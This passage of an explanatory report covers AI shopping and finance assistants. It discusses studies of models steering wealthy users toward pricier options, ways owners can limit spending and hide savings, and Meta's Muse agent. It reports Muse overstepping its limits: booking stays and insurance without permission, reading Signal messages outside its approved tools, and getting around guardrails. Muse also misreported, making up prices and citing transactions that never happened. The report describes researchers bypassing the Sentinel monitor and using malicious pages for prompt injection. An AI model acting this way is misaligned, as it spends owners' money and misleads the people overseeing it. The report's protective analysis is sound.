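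Part of the effect is also simple arithmetic. If the cheapest flight costs $91 and the agent obeys a $200 limit, the wealth gap cannot exceed $109. A $600 limit would allow a much larger gap, but the study did not test a limit that high. An owner using this method needs a rough idea of what a cheap flight costs, because a high limit might rule out little besides first class. A limit set only in the request also cannot replace a cap enforced by a bank.

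### What ten emails gave away

An owner might never tell an assistant about their savings but still connect an email account so that it can find a hotel booking. To test what this would reveal, the researchers gave some agents an inbox of ten emails, two for each attribute, instead of a profile. Wealthy and poor users' emails had the same subject lines, so the agent had to open them to see any difference. For example, "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 for the wealthy user and wages of $31,400 for the poor one.

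The next table shows how the flight gap changed with what four of the models could see.

| What the agent could see | GPT-5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, through a lookup tool | $107 | $92 | $198 | $177 |
| Profile, in its instructions | $153 | $134 | $136 | $249 |
| Profile with finances blocked | −$11 | −$1 | $4 | $17 |
| Profile with employment blocked | $117 | $123 | $224 | $197 |
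| Email subject lines only | $1 | $0 | −$2 | −$1 |
| Up to two emails | $68 | $149 | $248 | $175 |
| Up to ten emails | $23 | $41 | $59 | $91 |

When the models saw only the subject lines, none had a wealth gap distinguishable from zero. When they had access to the whole inbox, the flight gap was on average about a third as large as when they had the lookup tool. An assistant can therefore change its recommendations because of a tax email, even if the owner has shared no financial profile.

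Limiting the agent to two emails widened the gap for several models. The flight gap for Opus 4.8 rose to $248, higher than with the full profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials. Priyanshu and colleagues think reading further emails diluted the financial information. The gap did not always shrink as the agent read more, however. For Opus 4.8, the insurance gap was $134 with two emails, $266 with four and $115 with all ten.

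The researchers probably contributed to the dilution by combining the users' five attributes freely. As a result, half of the users with large capital gains also had an email about avoiding eviction, and half had one about renewing their housing assistance. An agent was likely to find more contradictions as it read more. Most emails in a wealthy person's real inbox would be consistent with wealth, so the gap might not shrink as the assistant read more of them. But a real inbox may hold thousands of messages, and the assistant might never open the one about tax. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

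The emails also made the user's wealth obvious, for example by mentioning $847,000 in capital gains. The experiment is good evidence that information shared for one purpose can affect an unrelated purchase, but weaker evidence that an assistant can work out its owner's wealth from subtle clues.

### Blocking one attribute at a time

Blocking information about the user's finances almost eliminated the wealth gap, while blocking other attributes mostly did not. Blocking employment information widened the flight gap for 12 of the 13 models, and blocking health information reduced it for ten, but usually only slightly.

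The paper's main example of a gap that grew is GPT-5.5's on insurance, which rose by 40%, from $122 to $171 a month, when the researchers blocked employment. Elsewhere the paper gives the higher figure as $151, for blocking either employment or demographics (the user's neighbourhood). The detailed results list $171 for employment and $131 for demographics. The $151 is halfway between them, so it may be an average, but only $171 fits the 40% increase. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* attributes the increase to GPT-5, whose gap rose by only 10%, from $191 to $210.

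Another pair of results needs checking. Opus 4.8 has an insurance gap of exactly $317 both with employment blocked and with demographics blocked, and Sonnet 5 has a gap of exactly $195 in both conditions. These matches could be a coincidence, but they might also be a copying error.

The experiment can't show that owners can solve the problem by hiding their financial information. Its design made it almost inevitable that wealthy and poor users would get similar recommendations on average once the agent couldn't see their finances. Every wealthy user had a poor counterpart with the same kind of job, health, life events and neighbourhood, so the agent couldn't tell the two apart without financial information. Even if it had recommended much more expensive flights to executives than to hourly workers, the average gap between wealthy and poor users would still have been about zero, because both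 groups had equal numbers of executives.

Executives in expensive neighbourhoods are usually wealthier than hourly workers in poor ones. An assistant that knows its owner's job and address might recommend expensive options without seeing a bank balance, so hiding savings from it may not prevent this.

For the same reason, the experiment does not support the paper's claim that agents can reconstruct hidden financial information from the remaining attributes. This is plausible for real people, but in this test the other attributes contained no information about the user's finances. The increases after blocking employment may instead have occurred because blocking it removed a contradiction from half of the wealthy profiles, where an hourly job would have cast doubt on the user's wealth. Real profiles contain fewer such contradictions, so hiding a real owner's job might not widen the gap.

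### From invented users to real owners

The users, emails and lists of options in this study were all invented, so no owner lost money. Priyanshu and colleagues measured the price of the recommended options, but not whether anyone would have followed the recommendations or regretted doing so. Each trial was a single exchange. In a longer conversation, an owner could reply that $336 is too much, although an assistant with long-term memory might also learn in more detail what that owner can afford.

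The study compared only two levels of wealth, set far apart. Most owners fall between them, and the results do not show how an assistant would treat someone with $20,000 in savings compared with someone who has $5,000. The study also used neutral system instructions throughout, so it did not test whether telling the assistant to ignore the owner's wealth would have closed the gap.

The figures may not apply to the assistants people use. The researchers tested the GPT, Claude and Gemini models through the companies' developer interfaces, and the study did not include GPT-6 Astra, which runs OpenAI's dots, or any model from Meta. The News International reports that OpenAI said the version tested differs from its consumer shopping product, and that Anthropic and Google did not respond to Bloomberg's questions. The paper had not been peer reviewed.

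ProMarket describes a laboratory experiment in which 265 people each had €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and could keep whatever they didn't spend. Those who shopped with a chatbot tended to spend more than those who used an ordinary online search, without getting better products. One of the chatbots had instructions to push expensive items, but the others were ChatGPT and Gemini. The experiment suggests that chatbot advice can raise real spending, at least for small purchases, but it can't confirm the wealth gap because it didn't examine what the chatbots knew about people's wealth.

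### When the company has something to sell

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the conflict of interest that arises when a company earns money from advertising through its model. View from the Wing's *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* describes their test of 23 models as travel assistants. The sponsored flights cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the others $500 to $699. The system instructions told the models to favour the sponsors, whereas nobody told the agents in the wealth experiments to sell anything. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

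The models also recommended sponsored flights more often to users who seemed to have higher incomes (64.1%) than to others (48.6%). This fits with the wealth gap, though here the models also had a commercial instruction. View from the Wing objects that these users might well prefer a better airline, and that the test mainly shows that models follow instructions. The objection about preferences applies equally to neutral requests in the wealth experiments, but the one about instructions does not, because those agents were not told to favour expensive options.

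Users may be able to counter a sponsor's influence easily. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments by Wu and colleagues with 12 models and found that adding a request of about 30 tokens removed the preference for sponsored products in every model, except when those products were harmful. The same request may not close the wealth gap, which has a different cause. But an owner who has asked for the cheapest flight can look up the lowest fare on an ordinary search site and would notice a difference of $208 within a minute.

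## Why an owner might hide savings, and what hiding achieves

An owner might not tell an assistant about their savings for fear that it will overspend, obey a forged email, or recommend more expensive flights after seeing a large balance. There is little evidence that people do this. A few owners have written about what they keep from their assistants, but most of them describe something slightly different. The available surveys didn't ask about hiding savings, so it is unclear how common the practice is.

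The closest account is Letters and Prompts' *Keeping our Distance*, a blog post written as a letter to the blogger's OpenClaw assistant, Eduardo. The blogger and a partner want Eduardo to know them about as well as a colleague would. Eduardo has their names, phone numbers and a few preferences, and they may tell it more as they gain experience with it. They worry that it will let private details slip, perhaps in a cover letter, or give them to another bot that asks. The letter doesn't mention any savings of their own, but it does mention hobbyists who give their bots thousands of dollars in savings to trade with.

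Other owners write about limiting what an assistant can spend. In Codedojo's *OpenClaw*, a programmer in Japan describes running the software on a virtual machine (a simulated computer inside a real one) with its own email, Apple and Amazon accounts. The agent has a card that works only on Amazon's Japanese site, up to $300 a month, and has used it to buy a packet of spicy chips. He doesn't say whether the agent has access to his bank balance. Nika, in *How much do you trust AI agents?*, a discussion on the website Product Hunt, would set aside at most "an amount I'm willing to lose". Someone who replied also allows only a capped "burner" amount but lets AI read their finances to sort and forecast spending, so it may well have access to information about savings it can't spend.

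Users of Tiller, a budgeting spreadsheet, differ over how much to show an AI. In *Would you trust AI with your financial data?*, jackstein21 explains how he gave Claude read-only access to his whole spreadsheet. One person who replied prefers to send screenshots of selected data. These could easily leave out a savings account, though the person doesn't mention leaving one out. Another won't trust AI with any of their financial data. People who post about this online are probably more interested in software than most owners, and more alert to its risks.

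The surveys measure worry about sharing financial information, but people who worry may still share it. Deloitte surveyed almost 2,600 American bank customers and found that 72% were concerned about telling AI tools about their financial situation. ABA Banking Journal's *Survey finds many bank customers use gen AI, but don’t trust it* (2026) says the same 72% "hesitate" to share, which is a slightly stronger claim. El Issa and Renter's *Data* reports on a poll of 2,003 American adults, commissioned by the personal finance company NerdWallet in June 2026, in which 76% were concerned about sharing sensitive financial information with a chatbot. Yet of the 496 who had asked a chatbot about money, 77% had shared some personal information, 15% had shared a bank or credit card statement and 10% had shared account numbers.

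Only 27% of those users had shared their debt balances, but the other 73% weren't necessarily hiding anything. Some will have had no debts, and others will have asked questions whose answers didn't depend on their debts. Neither survey asked about savings that people hid from an assistant.

### Money out of reach and money out of sight

Hiding savings can mean putting them where the assistant can't move them, or keeping it from finding out that they exist. Reachable money is everything the assistant could spend or move, including credit and overdrafts. Known money is everything the owner has told the assistant about or that it can infer, whether or not it can move the money.

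| The savings are | What this limits | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable and known | Bad advice due to missing facts | Any failure can spend the savings, and a leak can reveal them |
| Reachable but unknown | Steering and leaks, until the assistant looks | Any failure can spend the savings, perhaps without the assistant recognising them |
| Known but out of reach | Direct losses from instability, overreach and prompt injection | Steering, leaks, and advice that persuades the owner to move the money |
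| Unknown and out of reach | Those direct losses, and much of the steering and leaking | Advice that ignores the savings |

An assistant should not have access to money it doesn't know about. Lobstar Wilde, the crypto agent that gave away its entire token balance, seems to have been in this position after a crash wiped out its record of what the wallet held. A household can create the same problem by sharing a bank login so that the assistant can pay one bill, without mentioning that the login also opens the savings account.

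A TechRadar writer says in *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts* that he has shared login details for his own tests, but only so that AI could look at very specific parts of his finances and "never to touch them". If the login was an ordinary one, it also gave the assistant write access, and he was relying on the assistant not to use it.

### The most an assistant could lose

Financial advice for owners already includes putting money out of an assistant's reach. Aaron Painter, who runs the identity verification company Nametag, recommends giving the agent a separate checking account with a limited balance, according to Kiplinger. Axios' *AI's threat to your money* quotes Laura Spiekerman, a founder of the fraud prevention firm Alloy, on a similar arrangement in cryptocurrency. People keep everyday money in a "hot" wallet connected to software and long-term savings in a "cold" wallet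 that stays offline, and can protect each differently. She was talking about fraud in general, but the idea also applies to assistants.

Suppose an owner has $40,000 in savings, and moves $2,000 of it into a checking account for the assistant. The other $38,000 stays at a different bank. The owner also has a credit card with $10,000 of unused credit, and the checking account has a $500 overdraft. The most the assistant could spend is:

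**Largest direct loss = balances it can move + overdraft it can use + credit it can use**

| What the assistant can use | Largest direct loss |
|---|---|
| Everything | $40,000 + $500 + $10,000 = $50,500 |
| The $2,000 account, with the overdraft turned off | $2,000 |
| The $2,000 account, with the overdraft left on | $2,500 |
| The same account and overdraft, plus the credit card saved at a shop | $12,500 |
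| The $2,000 account, if the bank covers any shortfall from savings | $40,000 |

Without separation, the owner could lose more than the entire savings, because the assistant can also run up debt. The separate account limits the loss to $2,000, but only if the owner also deals with the overdraft and the card. The last row is the easiest to overlook. Some banks automatically top up a checking account from a linked savings account, and customers often sign up for this service to avoid fees. If the owner kept both accounts at one bank, this service would undo the separation.

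The formula doesn't depend on what the assistant knows. As long as the assistant can't move the $38,000, the limit is $2,000 whether the owner has hidden that money, mentioned it once or uploaded every statement.

The limit has gaps. It applies only between top-ups, so an owner whose bank automatically refills the account with $2,000 every month could lose $6,000 in three months if they don't check it. The programmer in Japan puts his worst case at $500 and a few throwaway accounts, but two unnoticed months on his card would come to $600. He also pays by use for the models his agent runs on. He says using the best one for everything could easily cost $30 to $120 a day, so five days at $120 could add another $600 unless he has capped that bill too.

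An account balance also doesn't limit what an assistant can commit its owner to paying. If it signs a two-year phone contract, the owner may still owe the money after the account is empty. The owner can also still be talked into moving the $38,000 personally, as a customer might be by a phishing message like the one in the Bunq test.

The separate account also has to hold enough money to be useful. With $2,000, the assistant can pay an ordinary month's bills, but with $200 it might miss the rent and incur a late fee. A sensible balance is roughly what the assistant has to pay before the next top-up, which the owner always makes by hand.

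### What secrecy may add

Hiding the savings might still reduce steering. In experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues, blocking financial information nearly closed the wealth gap on flights, though a firm price limit had a similar effect on most of the capable models without hiding anything.

Hiding savings also means there is less to leak. In *Seeking free money advice from AI?* (Sahadi, 2026), the security specialist Rachel Tobac says an attacker could use a leaked credit card statement to send a phishing message that appears to come from a shop listed on it. Money's *Why You Should Never Share Your Financial Data With ChatGPT* adds that ChatGPT and Gemini store conversations, so anyone who breaks into the account can read them. Ramayya Krishnan, a Carnegie Mellon professor, told the magazine that staff at OpenAI and Google also review a sample of conversations.

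Owners can misjudge where their data goes. The Tiller user says that his data never leaves his computer, because the server that connects Claude to his spreadsheet runs there. But Claude runs on remote machines, so whatever it reads from the spreadsheet is sent to them. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, describes the same risk. OpenClaw runs on the owner's computer, but it may send messages, files and emails to an outside model without the owner realising.

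Experts disagree about whether a balance is worth protecting. U.S. Bank's *How to use AI for budgeting (without oversharing)* lists a savings balance and total debt as safe to share, and account numbers, passwords and photographs of statements as unsafe. *Money* advises never entering account balances and suggests giving a range instead. Much of this disagreement depends on whether the AI can identify the user. U.S. Bank tells its readers to keep conversations anonymous, and a figure of $38,000 without a name is of little use to a thief. An assistant connected to the owner's email has access to the owner's name, address and probably bank, so a thief who got the same figure from it would know whom to target. A range such as "more than six months of expenses" reveals less and is enough for most advice.

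Finally, an assistant looking for money can't go after savings it doesn't know about. No case of an assistant doing this has been documented so far. A more ordinary concern is overreach. An assistant that runs out of money halfway through a task might look for more in an account it knows about at another bank. An outsider who has taken control of the assistant could do worse. The programmer in Japan points out that they could simply ask it to go through the owner's files and work out how to do the most damage.

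In both cases, secrecy is a backup. If the separation has a hole that the owner hasn't noticed, secrecy makes the assistant or the intruder less likely to look for it.

### How the secret gets out

Savings are hard to hide from an assistant that has access to the rest of an owner's life. Banks email their customers about statements, interest rates and maturing deposits. In the experiments by Priyanshu and colleagues, as few as two emails changed what some models recommended.

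A tax form can give away the balance even if it doesn't state it. American banks send customers a yearly record of the interest they have earned, and an assistant that helps with a tax return will need to see it. Savings of $38,000 at 4% earn $1,520 a year. Anyone who sees that figure and can guess the rate needs only to divide:

**$1,520 ÷ 0.04 = $38,000**

Transfers reveal savings too. If $500 leaves the connected checking account every month for an account the owner has never named, the assistant may reasonably conclude that the owner is saving. After five years, it can also estimate that at least $30,000 has gone there. The data aggregator MX uses transactions this way to find accounts that customers haven't connected. MX's *The Next Generation of Financial Trust* reports that people connect an average of three accounts when they join its platform, and that their transactions reveal another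 three. MX has a commercial interest in showing how much its data can reveal, and the extra accounts may include loans and credit cards as well as savings. Even so, an owner who connects only one account is probably wrong to assume that the assistant can't detect the others.

An assistant on the owner's computer may not need any of these clues. IMDA warns that OpenClaw can by default open any file that the person who installed it can open, including stored login tokens and session data. It could also open a folder of downloaded statements.

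In all these cases the assistant learns about the savings but doesn't necessarily gain the power to move them. Passwords and account recovery are more serious because they can give the assistant access to the savings. A shared bank login usually shows every account the customer has at that bank, and an owner who uses the same password at two banks may expose the accounts at both by sharing it. TechRadar's *Bank of America tells customers to stop sharing banking passwords with AI* reports that the bank has asked customers not to give their details to any AI tool that offers to act for them.

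An assistant that manages its owner's inbox might be able to reset a password nobody ever gave it, because many websites let customers reset forgotten passwords through a link or code sent by email. The programmer in Japan set up a Gmail account for his agent so that it could sign up for services and pass two-factor checks by itself. An agent with access to its owner's inbox could use it the same way. He verified the agent's Amazon account with a phone number it can't use, and the same precaution would work for savings if the bank sent reset links and codes only to an email address and phone that the assistant can't access.

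An owner with limited time should fix the passwords and recovery settings first and leave the tax forms for later. Keeping the savings at a different bank helps, as does leaving that bank's password out of any browser or password manager the assistant uses. The virtual machine is a more technical precaution, and IMDA warns that it may not isolate an agent enough without further safeguards. IMDA recommends testing restrictions by asking the agent to do something it shouldn't be able to do. To test the separation, an owner could ask the assistant to transfer $1 from savings. Secrecy is harder to test, because asking the assistant how much money it thinks the owner has may prompt it to find out.

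### What it costs to leave the assistant in the dark

Suppose another owner has $8,000 in savings earning 4% and owes $5,000 on a credit card that charges 24%. An assistant that knows about both will probably suggest using $5,000 of the savings to pay off the card. An assistant that knows only about the card can't suggest it. Each year the debt remains, the owner pays $1,200 in interest and earns $200 on the $5,000 that could have cleared it:

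**$5,000 × (24% − 4%) = $1,000**

The assistant may instead propose a repayment plan based on the owner's income. At $250 a month, clearing the card would take 26 months and cost about $1,450 in interest. If the owner paid it off at once from savings and then put the same $250 a month back, they would lose less than $200 in savings interest. The repayment plan would look sensible, and would be correct for someone with no savings.

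Keeping the savings can be worth some of that $1,000. Paying off the card leaves $3,000, and someone who expects to lose their job might prefer to keep $8,000 in cash, since the card company could cut their credit limit just when they needed it. But the owner should make that choice knowingly. The owner knows about the savings and can do the same calculation without help, so hiding them costs money only if the owner follows the assistant's plan without accounting for them. People who use an assistant to avoid thinking about money are more likely to do that.

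An assistant that doesn't know about its owner's savings can give other bad advice too. It might recommend a loan for a $3,000 boiler, or insurance with a needlessly low deductible. It could also give false information in the owner's name. A form for student aid or income support may ask about savings, and an assistant that doesn't know of any might enter zero. The owner would then have signed a false statement, which could cost them more than a few years of card interest.

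If the $2,000 in the separate account earns nothing when it could have earned 4%, the owner with $40,000 loses $80 a year, a small price for protecting the other $38,000. Putting money out of the assistant's reach costs little and sets a definite limit on losses. Keeping it secret from the assistant can cost a good deal more, and the benefit is harder to measure.

### Telling it everything, or telling it what is off limits

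The strongest reason to tell an assistant everything is that financial decisions depend on one another. Origin's *Can AI Actually Manage Your Money for You?* argues that a useful system needs to see income, spending, savings, debts, bills and goals together. Origin sells such a product, but the card example supports its argument. El Issa and Renter also say that debt balances and interest rates can help a chatbot draw up a personal repayment plan. When their colleague Kimberly Palmer asked ChatGPT about saving for college, it gave her a helpful chart of monthly targets but didn't show how to balance them against her other goals, such as retirement.

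There is less evidence that fuller disclosure leads to better results. Of the roughly 130 people in the NerdWallet poll who had acted on a chatbot's financial advice, 39% said it had improved their finances and 29% said it had hurt them. These are people's own judgments, and the published results don't compare those who shared a lot of information with those who shared a little.

IMDA is more cautious and advises individuals not to use OpenClaw's open-source version for financial transactions or give it access to any financial information. That advice concerns experimental software with few built-in protections, so it may be too strict for a read-only connection in a more carefully controlled product. IMDA accepts that an assistant needs broad access to be helpful, but says that owners should take on the added risk by choice and not because they overlooked a default setting. Meow's *How to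 Give an AI Agent Finance Access Without Revealing Every Dollar* advises businesses on giving an agent partial access, though Meow is a financial technology company that sells the controls the guide recommends.

For most households, a reasonable middle course is to tell the assistant that the savings exist but give it no access to them. It can then take them into account but cannot spend them, even if it later loses the instruction to leave them alone.

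However, an assistant told only that the savings are off limits may also leave them out of its advice, and the owner in the card example would keep losing about $1,000 a year. A better instruction would be: "I have about $8,000 in savings that you can't move. Tell me if using some of it would save me money, and I'll decide."

An owner who doesn't want even that much in the assistant's memory can split the work. IMDA recommends several agents with narrow roles over one that can do everything. One assistant could pay bills from the $2,000 account, with access to little other information. The owner could take larger questions to a separate chatbot with no connected accounts, giving rounded figures and no name. This takes more effort, and the two must be kept separate. If they share a user account with saved memories, what the owner tells the chatbot about the savings may become available to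 the assistant that pays the bills.

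## Spending limits, approvals and withdrawal of access

An owner who gives an assistant its own $2,000 account still has to decide how the assistant may spend that money. The simplest way to set a limit is to tell the assistant, for example, "never pay more than $50 without asking me". A limit set only in a request holds only while the assistant follows it, and an unstable assistant may not. If the owner sets the same limit with the card issuer, the issuer refuses any larger payment.

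NVIDIA's guide for developers makes the general point that a security control isn't effective if the agent can decline to use it. By this standard, a budget checker that the assistant is supposed to call before each payment isn't effective, because the assistant might not call it. A limit at the bank can also fail, because an assistant that logs in with the owner's password may be able to change the limit in the account settings.

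The table lists the main controls. An owner will usually need several, because each checks something different.

| Control | What it checks | Who enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time card | Amount, merchant, earlier use | Card issuer | The shop has another card on file |
| Cap per payment | Size of each payment | Bank, card issuer or wallet | Many small payments |
| Cap per day or month | Total for the period | Bank, card issuer or wallet | Spending on both sides of the reset |
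| Merchant or payee list | Who receives the money | Bank, card issuer or wallet | A bad purchase from an approved shop |
| Delay | Nothing, but the owner has time to object | Bank | The owner doesn't look, or a bill is late |
| Owner approval | Whatever the owner notices | Wallet or harness | The owner approves without reading |
| Separate monitor | Whether an action looks acceptable | The assistant's maker | A harmful action looks ordinary |
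| Activity log | Nothing until somebody reads it | Whoever keeps the log | Nobody reads it, or it is wrong |
| Revocation | Whether access is still valid | The service that granted access | Another route stays open |

### Fifty dollars, twenty times a day

A cap on each payment doesn't limit the number of payments. If an assistant is stuck in a loop and pays $50 twenty times a day, it spends $1,000 a day without ever breaking a $50 cap. It can continue until the owner notices or the money runs out:

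**Largest loss before discovery = the smaller of (reachable money) and (cap per payment × number of payments made)**

The next table applies this to the owner from the earlier example, whose assistant had access to $50,500 before the owner switched to a separate $2,000 account. The last column adds a daily cap of $100.

| Owner notices after | $50,500 reachable | $2,000 reachable | $2,000 reachable, $100 daily cap |
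|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| 2 days | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| 7 days | $7,000 | $2,000 | $700 |
| 30 days | $30,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |

Twenty payments a day is an assumption, and a faulty program could pay much more often. A daily cap limits each day's loss regardless of the number of payments. But a $100 cap that resets at midnight would allow $100 at 11:55 pm and another $100 ten minutes later. An alert for every payment helps the owner notice the problem sooner. An owner who reads the first alert and freezes the card at once might lose only $50.

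Low caps also block payments the owner wants. A $50 cap would block a $1,500 rent payment, but raising the cap to $1,500 would let a faulty assistant empty an account holding $2,000 in two payments. A better rule would allow $1,500 once a month to the landlord and $50 to anyone else. If the bank doesn't offer limits for each payee, the owner can set up the rent as a standing payment that the assistant doesn't control.

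A list of approved merchants would probably not have prevented Operator's egg purchase, since anyone who buys groceries online might well have approved Instacart. Lists work better against payments to account numbers the assistant has made up or copied from a forged email, because those payees are new. Delaying the first payment to any new payee would give the owner a chance to catch the same mistakes, as long as the bank notifies the owner through a channel the assistant doesn't manage.

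### How Muse pays

Meta's Muse pays through Link, Stripe's wallet, which combines several of these controls. As Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay*, a purchase through Link's wallet for agents works like this:

1. The owner connects the assistant to Link through an OAuth login.
2. The assistant sends a spending request and explains what it wants to buy.
3. Link notifies the owner, who approves or refuses the request.
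4. If the owner approves, Link gives the assistant a one-time card or a payment token. Link can restrict either one to a particular amount, currency and merchant.
5. The assistant uses it to pay.

The assistant can't skip the third step, because it has nothing to pay with until Link issues the card or token. Operator had a rule about asking before purchases, but no similar restriction to enforce it.

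According to Stripe, Muse uses a one-time card only at shops that don't accept Link. At the more than 1 million businesses that do, it pays with a method the owner has saved in Link. In both cases the owner approves the total in the chat, and Muse never sees the payment details.

When Stripe launched the wallet, every request needed the owner's approval. Hill wrote that the company planned to let owners set spending limits and choose when an agent could act without asking. That would be more convenient, but the limits would then have to stop mistakes that an owner might otherwise catch.

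Like the Dots wallet, Link doesn't cover cards already saved with a shop. The owner also depends partly on the assistant's explanation of the purchase. A one-time card limited to $80 stops the shop from charging $90, but the limit won't help the owner notice that the assistant has chosen the wrong size or mistaken a subscription for a single purchase.

### Whether owners read what they approve

If every purchase needed approval, an assistant that makes 20 purchases a day would send about 600 requests a month. An owner who has approved the first 200 without finding a problem is likely to read the next 400 less carefully. Indirect evidence from Muse suggests that people don't always understand what they have allowed.

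In September 2026, an outside researcher reported a flaw that could have given an attacker access to an owner's cloud computer, including emails and files. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, the attack required the owner to ask Meta's assistant, Muse, to open a link to a malicious page, and then to press "allow" on a prompt that contained a security notice. Meta responded by making its warnings clearer and more prominent, so it presumably doubted that the old notice would stop everyone, though these reports don't show how many owners would have pressed "allow". Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* says that Meta first gave the flaw the third-highest of its five severity ratings. A Meta spokesperson later said this was a mistake and that the company had lowered the rating.

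*Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times, describes another case. Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. She wrote that she hadn't given it access to other apps and didn't recall being asked. A colleague found that Muse's default setup on Android included permission to read notifications. Google says that users must deliberately grant this permission. If both accounts are right, she approved it without realising what it covered.

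Owners can make approvals more useful by requiring fewer of them. They might approve only large payments and payments to new payees, and rely on the caps for small, routine ones. With a $100 daily cap, they could lose at most $100 a day on payments they never looked at. An approval prompt should also show the details that matter. A list of the items, as in the Dots wallet, gives the owner more chances to spot an error than a total alone.

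### Sentinel

Sentinel, a second agent, checks what Muse sends to the internet, including payments. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta designed the system on the assumption that someone may be attacking Muse through the text it reads.

The harness, the owner's workspace and Muse's tools run in a closed-off part of Muse's cloud computer. Meta keeps the security services and more sensitive data in the rest of the computer, which a program is not supposed to be able to control even if it has full control of the closed-off part. Muse can't override Sentinel's decisions, and separate models check the inputs and outputs of Muse's own model for signs of prompt injection.

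If this works as Sheasha describes, it passes NVIDIA's test, because Muse can't skip the check. But Sentinel still has to judge whether an action is acceptable, and an email accepting a new phone contract looks much the same whether or not the owner wants the contract. Sentinel could also share some of Muse's blind spots, as the AI boss in Anthropic's shop did with the agent it supervised. Sheasha acknowledges that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", but expects these protections to make them less frequent and less damaging.

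### What staff and outside testers found

Meta employees were reporting problems in the week of the launch. Katie Paul of Reuters describes internal posts about an agent that got around its guardrails and exposed a person's private iCloud photos. The user had asked it to identify toys in pictures from a child's birthday party. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Reuters the company had delayed the release in April to make Muse more secure. He said the extra work had brought it up to the "minimum bar", but that nobody could promise there would never be a mistake.

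The photos did not involve payments, but some later reports do. For its November investigation, Reuters reviewed more than two dozen internal posts about unwanted actions since the launch. One employee reported that Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. According to The Straits Times, Muse also made up prices for products that employees bought, which cost them money. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats*, which relays an article by Ars Technica, adds that Muse mistakenly signed up a tester's dog for insurance at $888 a month, up from $200.

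The Airbnb booking seems to conflict with Meta's statement that Muse checks with the owner before purchases. Muse may have failed to ask, or the employee may have approved the booking without noticing. Or Muse may have used a card saved with Airbnb, in which case the purchase would not have needed approval through Link. Removing the saved card would fix only this last problem.

Meta called the cases Reuters described "isolated incidents". It also told Ars Technica that employees use different versions of Muse than the public does, so some of these faults may never have reached ordinary owners. Muse has had more than 10 million downloads, but the posts can't give a failure rate, because many came from a group where staff go to report problems.

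Outsiders have tested Muse's safeguards since the launch, but they have mostly examined access to data rather than payments. Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit research group, to find out how Muse had reached the Signal messages. On an Android phone and a Mac, Muse read the messages using permissions from its initial setup, bypassing the "Connector" tool that Meta provides for linking apps. An iPhone blocked the same requests. An owner who checks only the list of connected apps may therefore underestimate what Muse can see.

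Security researchers found other weaknesses, which Meta has since fixed. Columbus (2026) reports in *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* that Patrick Wardle, a Mac security specialist, showed how malicious software already on an owner's Mac could take over their Muse session. TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* reports that the security firm NebuSec got past Sentinel in a contained test and could change the owner's stored conversations, though there is no evidence anyone exploited the flaws.

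Meta pays outside researchers who report such problems. By early November, it had paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings out of more than 630 reports, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. One researcher used a malicious web page to make Muse take actions its safeguards should have blocked. Meta says its software now detects that attack and 100 variations of it, but its disclosure includes no independent confirmation and no figure for how often the software blocks harmless pages by mistake. The 64 findings show that an owner shouldn't treat Sentinel as a replacement for a cap at the bank, though they aren't evidence that Muse is less safe than its competitors, because a company that offers large rewards will hear about more flaws.

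### Records, and cutting off access

Muse has a record of its past and planned actions. The plans may be more useful than the history, since the owner can still object to them. But this record comes from the assistant's own system, so an owner also needs one from the bank or card issuer. Some employees said that Muse had told them about transactions that never happened, and only an outside record can show whether a transaction took place.

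An assistant shouldn't be the only thing watching for strange payments. Paul reports that an employee who asked Muse to look out for tickets that sell out quickly told colleagues that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and silently ignored some errors. If an assistant stopped checking the owner's account in the same way, the lack of warnings would make it look as if there were no strange payments. Alerts from the bank would still work, because they don't depend on the assistant.

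If a payment looks wrong, the owner should first freeze the card or account at the bank. This stops most new payments from it, however they are made, and many owners can do it from a phone, whereas Summer Yue couldn't stop her OpenClaw agent from hers. The owner can then remove the assistant from the wallet, end its sessions at shops and disconnect its other services. Disconnecting the assistant only in its own settings is less certain to work, because that relies on the maker's software to give up the access.

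Permissions on a phone or computer are easy to miss. Apple tightened its controls in a test version of macOS on 16 November 2026, after the reports about Meta's Muse AI, but IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* notes that permissions people had already granted would stay in effect. An owner who installed an assistant before the change still has to find the old permissions and turn them off.

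An assistant with access to a phone's notifications can read any balances in bank alerts and any login or reset codes in text messages, even if the owner has never connected a bank account. The owner can prevent this by turning off the permission or by receiving the alerts and texts on a phone without the assistant.

Revoking an assistant's access won't recover a completed payment or cancel a contract. In the dog insurance case, a $50 spending cap would have blocked the first $888 premium, but the owner would still have had to sort out the policy with the insurer.

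### Permission signed in advance

Link asks the owner about a purchase just before it happens. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also covers purchases made while the owner is away, by recording the owner's permission in a form that shops and payment companies can check. According to IBM's *AI gets a wallet*, AP2 uses "mandates", digital contracts with a cryptographic signature. The signature is a code produced with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one digit of the contract has changed.

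When the owner is present, AP2 uses two mandates. The first, an intent mandate, records the request, such as "find me a pair of white shoes". The assistant then searches and shows the owner the results. If the owner agrees to a purchase, they sign the second, a cart mandate, which fixes the exact item and price. Under this system, Operator could have searched for eggs, but it would not have had a signed cart mandate to buy them. That would have helped only if Instacart had refused to charge the saved card without one.

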